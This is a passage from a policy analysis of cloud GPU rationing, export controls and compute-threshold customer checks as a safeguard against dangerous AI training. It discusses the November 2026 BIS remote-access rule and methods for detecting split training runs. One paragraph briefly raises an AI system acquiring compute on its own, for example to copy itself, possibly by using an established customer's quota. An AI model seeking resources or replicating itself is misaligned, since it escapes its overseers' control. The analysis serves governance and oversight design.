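Tan notes an argument that the problem is small for individual renters, because INF Tech's cluster is large enough to fine-tune frontier models but "orders of magnitude" too small to train new ones. This exaggerates the gap if the frontier begins at 10^26 FLOP, which the cluster could reach in a year and a half. It is more accurate for a run as large as Grok 4's, which would take the cluster almost eight years. The argument does not apply to Tencent or ByteDance.

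Some Chinese developers have reportedly trained leading models this way. Tom's Hardware's *China's top AI firms shift model training overseas to access Nvidia GPUs* cites Financial Times reporting that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their Qwen and Doubao models at least partly on Nvidia chips in overseas clusters.

None of this shows that these companies planned anything dangerous. OECD's *Tencent Circumvents US Export Controls to Access Nvidia Blackwell AI Chips* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classifies the Tencent deal as a hazard, meaning it could plausibly lead to harm, because no actual harm had been reported. But the US government had already decided that selling such chips to Chinese companies was a security risk. A screen based on that policy would at least have questioned these customers.

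Providers that rationed capacity on commercial grounds gave these customers contracts. The providers had ample opportunity to learn who the customers were, and being well known probably helped Tencent and ByteDance. Tan writes that Chinese customers have reserved much of South-East Asia's new computing capacity for five to seven years, the kind of commitment that providers and their lenders want. A provider that learns who a customer is will refuse it only if it has a reason to object to what it learns.

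### Which rentals were lawful

In May 2026 Tan called these arrangements "perfectly legal", even for data centres inside the United States. The Information had reported that ByteDance rented Nvidia chips from Oracle for use there.

A new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American agency in charge of export controls, changed the position abroad when it took effect on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will supply a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, including China. A data centre that already serves such a customer has 90 days to get a licence if it wants to continue.

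The threshold is low by the standards of frontier training. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), 758 H100s or 334 B200s would exceed it. At 40 per cent of peak, 758 H100s running for a year would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of a frontier-scale run. All three clusters in the table are well above the threshold.

BIS also says some earlier rentals were already illegal. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains the agency's reading of an older rule, under which an exporter needed a licence if a covered company bought the chips or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. On that reading, it would have been legal for a data centre to rent Tencent a tenth of its chips, but might not have been legal for one to mainly serve ByteDance.

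That reading is disputed. WilmerHale points out that BIS previously advised that providing computing capacity as a service was not subject to its export regulations, because the provider shipped nothing to the user. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about earlier data centres "contestable". Most people in the industry therefore understood the rentals of 2025 and early 2026 to be lawful, but BIS could still argue that some were not.

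The new rule has its own limits as a safety screen. It depends mainly on where a company has its headquarters, so a dangerous project based in France or Canada would not trigger it. It also does not cover data centres in the United States, according to National Law Review, so an arrangement like ByteDance's with Oracle falls outside it.

The rule still had an effect that commercial rationing had not had. In the Bloomberg interview that The Business Times republished, Ronit Jain of Liquid Compute said that the Asian neoclouds selling to Tencent and other Chinese companies now had excess capacity. The providers already knew who these customers were, but serving them could now bring a penalty.

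### Dividing a run into parts

A provider that sees only part of a large run may fail to notice it. Compute structuring exploits this, and a quota offers little protection because it usually covers one account, project or subscription at one company. Tan adds that a shell company could conceal who owns a customer.

Seferis and Fist argue that providers could probably detect compute structuring if they worked together. They consider three broad ways a developer might attempt it: running the parts of a training job one after another, running them at the same time, or disguising the job as something else. They treat all three as threats to prepare for and cite no confirmed case.

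Their argument depends on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten providers can host the training of a frontier model.
- Providers can record how much computing each job uses and how much data its machines exchange.
- Providers know who their customers are.
- Providers report large jobs to one another or to a central body.
- Developers want to finish training within about 18 months.

The second assumption is reasonable, since providers already collect much of this information. The first may not stay true. Aolani was founded in late 2023, and by March 2026 it was planning a cluster that could complete a frontier-scale run in about five weeks.

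On the third, Seferis and Fist say that cloud companies already have to verify customers' identities. But Egan and Heim found no such duty for American providers in 2023, and Baptista and colleagues report that a rule the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 was still unfinished that August. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that the fourth is only partly in place and would require political agreement among countries. Commercial rationing does not provide it, because competing companies have no ordinary business reason to tell one another about their largest customers.

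In the first of the proposed method's two steps, the provider checks each job against three limits: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the connections between machines. A job above all three counts as training, and one above only some counts as potential training. Seferis and Fist suggest setting the first limit at 10^24 operations when the legal threshold is 10^26, so that the provider can still detect the parts of a divided run. Our newcomer's 1,000 H100s would pass 10^24 operations in about a month.

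In the second step, the provider or a central body adds up each customer's possible training jobs, combining those that follow one another and those that run together while exchanging a lot of data. If the combined total or speed is too high, someone inspects the customer.

The speed limit is meant to be low enough that training a frontier model below it would take at least three or four years. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, the limit is roughly 2,000 to 2,700 H100s at 40 per cent of peak. The method would therefore flag many ordinary AI companies, along with anyone hiding a larger project. Seferis and Fist accept extra false alarms because they think missing a dangerous run would be worse, and because they expect that few companies will be able to afford frontier training.

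Seferis and Fist call detection "likely feasible" in their title, but they do not test the method on any real or simulated jobs. They argue, among other things, that disguising a job can add activity but cannot remove the computing and communication that training needs, so a job above the limits will stay above them. That is plausible, but a provider could not use it to estimate how many false alarms to expect or how accurate its measurements would be. They also note that the public datasets of cloud jobs do not represent frontier training, which would make a realistic test difficult.

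They also say the method would fail if developers learned to train the parts of a frontier model almost independently, because there would be too little communication between the parts to connect them. The experiments they cite cut communication about 500-fold, but used only four servers of eight GPUs each and models of at most a billion parameters. It was unknown whether this would work at frontier scale.

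### Prevention, delay and a record

Rationing can keep a dangerous customer from getting GPUs, make the customer wait, or leave evidence that someone can use later. The case for rationing as a safety measure is different for each of these effects.

Prevention is the weakest part of the case. At frontier scale, rationing reliably stops customers who cannot pay, but the price would have stopped most of them anyway. It may also stop a few who can pay but look unreliable, some of whom could be dangerous. A well-funded customer with a plausible business can keep asking providers until one agrees. INF Tech, a start-up that American policy barred from buying Blackwell chips, was using 2,300 of them at about the time Krea was renting several hundred.

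Egan and Heim mention that providers might also want to stop an AI system that seeks computing power for itself, for example to make copies of itself. They want providers to confirm that a legitimate legal entity is behind each account. A default quota of zero would slow down an AI system that opened a new account, just as it slows down a student. It would not stop an AI system working inside an established customer's account, because the system could use the quota that customer already had.

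Rationing more plausibly delays dangerous customers than stops them. In the spring of 2026, customers were waiting weeks or months even for older chips, and a dangerous project without a contract would have had to wait too. But the length of the wait depended on the market, and in 2024 the same project could have found a cluster quickly. In both years, harmless customers without contracts faced the same wait as dangerous ones.

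Seferis and Fist show why a long enough delay could matter even if secret training remains possible. They want their method to stretch such training to three years or more, by which time the best models would have improved and others would have had time to respond. Rationing has never imposed a delay close to that long on a customer who could pay.

The computing a run needs also falls while the customer waits. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. If that continued for three years, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 3.7 × 10^24, only slightly more than the largest self-service booking at AWS can supply. A delay is therefore valuable only if someone uses the time to prepare.

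The record may be the most useful of the three effects. A provider that has rented out a large cluster has a contract, a series of payments and a count of chip-hours. Heim and colleagues point out that such records link computing to real people and organisations, which could help investigators after an incident. The records can help even if the provider suspected nothing at the time.

However, an intermediary weakens the record. In Shenzhen University's case, AWS may have known only about Yunda Technology. Reuters found the university's name in a public tender, and a private company would have had no reason to publish a tender. A shared pool of GPUs or a resold contract can hide the user in the same way.

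A refused request leaves fewer records than an approved one. The provider may keep the form or the emails, but it has no payments or chip-hours to record. If the same customer later approaches another provider, that provider would not ordinarily see the form or emails.

Someone also has to look at the records. Tan notes that cloud companies have the technical ability to monitor what customers run but generally say they don't, partly to protect customers' privacy. American intelligence agencies can legally obtain information about foreigners abroad from American cloud companies. Tan thinks this is probably why Chinese companies prefer to rent computing power outside the United States, where the US government has less power to collect that information.

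## Could quotas be turned into a deliberate check?

A provider could add a safety check to its quota process without building much from scratch. Customers apply before they use the chips, so the provider can still refuse. They already state the quantity they want, and software or staff already review the request. AWS and Parasail also require customers with large requests to explain what they need the machines for. But reviewers are not looking for danger, and they have no rule for what to do if they find it.

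A check tied to the quota form would also miss the customers who matter most. Companies that want very large clusters, such as Tencent, negotiate contracts instead, so the check would apply to students but not to them. It would work better if it were based on how many chips a customer can use, however the customer got them.

### A worked design

A law could require providers to run a check whenever one customer's access reaches an illustrative threshold, such as the equivalent of 1,000 H100s. A frontier-scale run takes a year on about 8,000 H100s, so a developer would have to split the chips among at least eight providers to stay below the threshold at each one. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can host such training.

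Nothing would change for customers requesting fewer than 1,000 GPUs. A university laboratory that wants 64 would face the same commercial review as today, and might still not get them. A customer with 999 H100s could perform about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in a year at 40 per cent of peak, an eighth of the compute used in a frontier-scale run. The check would therefore miss some models above the EU's compute threshold, but it would leave most customers alone.

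For requests of 1,000 chips or more, the provider would first identify the legal entity requesting them and its owner. If a broker, reseller or investment fund signs the contract, the provider would also need the name of whoever will use the machines. Shenzhen University's AWS account went through an intermediary, so checking only the buyer would have verified the intermediary instead of the university.

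The provider would then record whether the customer says it will train a new model, modify an existing one or serve users, and roughly how much computing the work will take. It cannot verify the customer's intentions, but it can later compare these answers with its usage records. If a customer says it will run a chatbot and its 1,000 chips then work in lockstep for two months, the provider has a reason to ask questions.

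A deliberate check would also add up the GPUs across linked accounts. Three accounts with 400 H100s each would count as one customer with 1,200 if they had the same owner, even if the chips were in different regions or the customer rented some on demand and reserved others.

Most customers would pass the check and get their chips. The provider would refuse those on a government list, such as the Entity List. Heim and Egan recommended this narrow kind of refusal in 2023, rather than barring whole countries. A salesperson is badly placed to judge whether a biology model is dangerous, so a public authority should make any decision that goes beyond checking a list.

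### What providers would have to change

| Present practice | What the check would need |
|---|---|
| AWS counts vCPUs, Azure counts cores and Google counts GPUs | One measure of chip performance |
| Limits cover an account, project or subscription, often in one region | A total for each customer and its owner |
| Sales staff handle large reservations and contracts | The same check before anyone signs |
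| Some limits rise automatically with use | A stop at the trigger until the provider finishes the check |
| Resellers and shared pools can hide the user | The user's name, passed on to the provider |
| The provider's own teams and partners get chips internally | The same records for internal use |
| Providers do not see one another's customers | A way to match customers who use several providers |

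American export rules already contain a common measure, total processing performance (TPP). It is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. For an H100 that is 990 × 16, or about 15,840. In 8-bit arithmetic the chip is twice as fast but the numbers are half as long, so its TPP stays the same. A trigger set at the equivalent of 1,000 H100s would be about 16 million TPP, which a customer would reach with 440 B200s. Unlike AWS's vCPU limits, a TPP trigger would not let customers get far more computing power by switching to newer chips.

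Matching customers across providers is harder. A company with 700 H100s at each of two clouds would have 1,400 in total without triggering a check. Heim and Egan want providers to share information about customers who are approaching the threshold, but they note that competition law restricts what rivals may tell each other. They suggest that providers could report to the government instead of each other, or use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that shows two parties which entries their lists share and hides the rest.

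If providers compared lists of every customer with 500 H100s or more, a developer would need about 16 providers to assemble 8,000 chips unnoticed. The method still depends on good identity checks, because the lists will not match if the customer used a different shell company at each provider.

### The cloud proposal of January 2024

The American government has tried several times to impose legal duties based on the amount of computing power used. President Biden's 2023 executive order told the Commerce Department to propose, by 28 January 2024, a rule requiring American cloud providers to identify and report foreign customers who used their services to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The order initially counted a model as large if its training took more than 10^26 operations, as Heim and Egan explain. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would also have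 to identify their customers.

That trigger was the size of a training run, which nobody knows for certain until the run is under way. A provider would have had to estimate it from the number of chips and the length of the rental. The department published its proposal that January but had not finished the rule by August, and no final version appears to have followed. President Trump revoked the order in 2025.

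### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

In its last days the Biden administration issued a much broader rule, which required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. It counted the chips that were shipped rather than those that were rented. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the rule sorted countries into tiers and limited how many chips some approved data-centre operators could receive in each country.

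Small orders were exempt from the licence under an exception called Low Processing Performance, which allowed a recipient in most countries up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. Those chips could perform about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, a fifth of a frontier-scale run. The buyer would still own them when the next year's allowance began, so its capacity could accumulate from year to year, unlike capacity rented under a quota.

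The rule took effect on 13 January 2025 but gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). BIS never enforced the rule. It told its officials not to in May 2025, but did not formally remove the regulations until November 2026.

In their place, BIS advised in May 2025 that supplying chips to a cloud company that trains models for Chinese firms was a red flag for possible military use, according to Mondaq. In January 2026, it began reviewing licence applications to sell the H200 and similar chips to China case by case. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists customer checks and safeguards on remote access among the conditions.

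### The measures of November 2026

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 contains two controls that press reports sometimes conflate. One requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The other is a remote-access control on foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies. The Business Times mentioned only the four South-East Asian countries and described the remote-access control as still to come. The official text from the Bureau of Industry and Security also lists Brazil, and both controls took effect on the same day.

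The shipping control applies regardless of quantity. It exempts companies with American headquarters or an American parent if the exporter files a monthly report. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), each report includes the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the number of units and the date.

The remote-access control has a quantity trigger, 12 million TPP, and comes closer than any earlier measure to the design above. The legal duty falls first on the chip supplier, which has to obtain and keep records of the data centre's customer checks, including whether companies from embargoed countries own or control any of its customers. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) treats a data centre's refusal to answer as a red flag that the supplier must resolve before going ahead. Holland & Knight's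 *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reads the text more strictly, as presuming in that case that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. On either reading, a data centre that wants more Nvidia chips has to be able to say who its customers are.

Several details address ways round the control. Data centres that pool their computing power over a network count as one. The control also covers a customer from an unrestricted country if it trains models for a Chinese company, as Holland & Knight explain. The duty continues after delivery, so a data centre that bought its chips for European customers needs permission before it switches them to ByteDance.

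The licence requirement has only one exemption based on purpose, which covers computing power used solely for commercial recommender systems, the systems that choose which products or videos a user sees. A&O Shearman note that the exemption excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software. The supplier has to file information with BIS to use the exemption, so somebody must record what the chips are for.

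The control still leaves out much of what a safety check would need. Its limit applies to the computing power at each data centre or linked group of data centres, not to the customer's total. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites and stay below the limit at every one. It could not easily train one large model on all 7,000, but it could run experiments or serve users. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether regulators would count the sites together, and whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

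| Measure | Quantity | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud proposal, January 2024 | Training runs above 10^26 operations | Proposed; no final rule appears to have followed |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Chips shipped to each recipient or country | Never enforced; formally withdrawn |
| Licence for shipments to five countries | None | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| Remote-access control | More than 12 million TPP, or 758 H100s | In force since 19 November 2026 |
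| Remote Access Security Act | Not given in reports | A bill |

The two November controls are an "interim final rule", which binds companies immediately, although BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may change it. Data centres already supplying a "significant volume" of computing to Chinese companies have until about 17 February to get a licence. A&O Shearman point out that the rule does not define "significant volume", though the term presumably includes anything above 12 million TPP.

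On 12 November, the chairmen of three House committees asked for the Remote Access Security Act and three related bills to go into the annual defence bill, according to National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China’s remote access*. BIS could withdraw its own rule, as it did the last one, but Congress would have to vote again to undo a statute.

### Would customers simply move?

Demand for computing can move quickly, as Chinese companies have shown. After they turned to renting chips abroad, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest chip importers, according to National Law Review. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that such rentals could make up a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026. Heim and Egan had warned that a broad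 ban on cloud access could send customers to countries with looser rules and encourage China to build its own supply.

A government can reduce this problem by attaching the duty to the chip. The November control applies to a data centre in any foreign country, whoever owns it. Almost everyone who wants the fastest chips wants American designs, so the control gives the United States more reach than a law for American clouds would. It loses that reach where buyers can get good alternatives to those chips, and it depends on one government's view of who is dangerous.

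Customers can also avoid a check by securing capacity before it takes effect. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Chinese AI companies were trying to lock in capacity abroad days before the rule came out. A check that applied only to new contracts would have missed any contracts they signed in time. The requirement to license existing services is meant to prevent that, so a quantity trigger for quotas should cover customers who are already above it.

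### Costs, privacy and incumbents

The threshold keeps the burden off small firms. At $2.74 an hour, 1,000 H100s cost about $24 million a year, and a company that can pay that can also prove who owns it. But if 20 start-ups with 50 GPUs each rent through one investor, the pool reaches the threshold although no member comes close. The investor could give the provider a list of members, and the provider could examine only those whose total rentals from that provider were large.

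Small providers have a better complaint, because the checks would take a larger share of their revenue. If the checks cost $500,000 a year in staff and software, a cloud with 1,000 H100s would spend about 2 per cent of its revenue on them, and one with 100,000 would spend 0.02 per cent. Exempting small or new clouds would be a mistake, however. Such an exemption could have covered Aolani, which was less than three years old when it planned ByteDance's cluster. Small clouds could instead share the cost of a joint checking service, which would make the checks cheaper for each of them without exempting any.

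Checks at the cloud would reduce customers' privacy, although Heim and Egan argue that they involve no trade-off because providers already record usage for billing. The usage data may be the same, but customers would also have to describe in writing what they plan to train, and their names would be passed to a government or a matching system. AWS, Google and Microsoft also develop AI themselves, and FTC staff found cloud companies using what they learned from AI partners for commercial ends. The law could bar a provider's product teams from seeing the forms, set a date for deleting them, and exclude the customer's code and training data from the check. Even then, customers would have to trust a competitor to follow its own rules.

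The same conflict of interest affects refusals. A hyperscaler could hold a rival's application in safety review for three months, and nobody outside would know whether caution or competition explained the delay. Large clouds could also bear the fixed costs more easily than small ones, so their support for such a law would be weak evidence of its merits. A deadline for the decision, a written reason for any refusal, and an appeal to someone outside the company would limit the abuse. The provider's own training runs should also go through the check, or the law would bind newcomers and exempt the companies most able to train frontier models.

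Commercial interest does not always favour regulation, though. The Tech Portal reports that Nvidia lobbied against the November rule and argued that it would backfire on the United States. On ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis called ByteDance "a top customer" of Oracle and Google. A check that excludes a rich customer costs companies like these far more than the paperwork does.

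### A number that ages

Counting in TPP solves the easier half of the ageing problem, because the count rises automatically when chips get faster, but it cannot correct for better algorithms. If better algorithms keep cutting the computing needed for a given ability to about a third each year, a trigger of 1,000 H100s would have to fall to 333 after one year, 111 after two and 37 after three to catch models of the same ability. The trigger would then also cover the university laboratory with 64 GPUs, which would need a background check.

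Lawmakers therefore have to decide what the trigger is for. If they want to watch the most capable models, they can leave it alone or raise it as the leading developers build larger clusters. If they fear one particular ability, such as help with designing a pathogen, they have to keep lowering it until it covers almost everyone, and at some point a check on the quantity of computing stops being useful. Heim and Egan want a threshold that the government updates as AI and its risks change, which is sensible for watching the most capable models but doesn't make the check useful against one particular ability.

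### When a refusal is expensive

A legal duty has an advantage over commercial rationing because it stays in force when GPU rents fall. But complying then costs providers more. In a shortage, a provider that turns away a customer for 1,000 H100s may find another within a week, losing about $460,000 at $2.74 per chip per hour. In a surplus, the same chips might stand idle for six months, which would lose the provider $8.8 million even at $2 an hour.

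A provider that cares only about money will obey if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, exceeds what it would lose by refusing the request. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, a penalty of $4.6 million is enough in the shortage, but the surplus requires $88 million. Fines are also less of a deterrent to a neocloud that expects to go bankrupt anyway. A law written during a shortage could therefore look effective for a year or two and then fail when a surplus arrives, unless inspections and penalties were strong enough to deter providers then too.

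The November rule threatens existing suppliers with "future export restrictions", which would cut them off from new American chips. That threat is severe for a growing cloud provider but weaker in a surplus, when a provider with idle capacity may not want more chips for some time.

Governments can lose their resolve too. BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, when GPU rental prices had been falling for more than a year. Morrison Foerster, however, mentions protests from industry and American allies, but not the state of the market. The current rule will be tested early, in February, when Asian cloud providers with large Chinese tenants and no licence will have to give up that revenue or risk their chip supply. Rental prices may still be falling when they decide. Asian providers with spare capacity have so far looked for American customers, which suggests that they expect enforcement.
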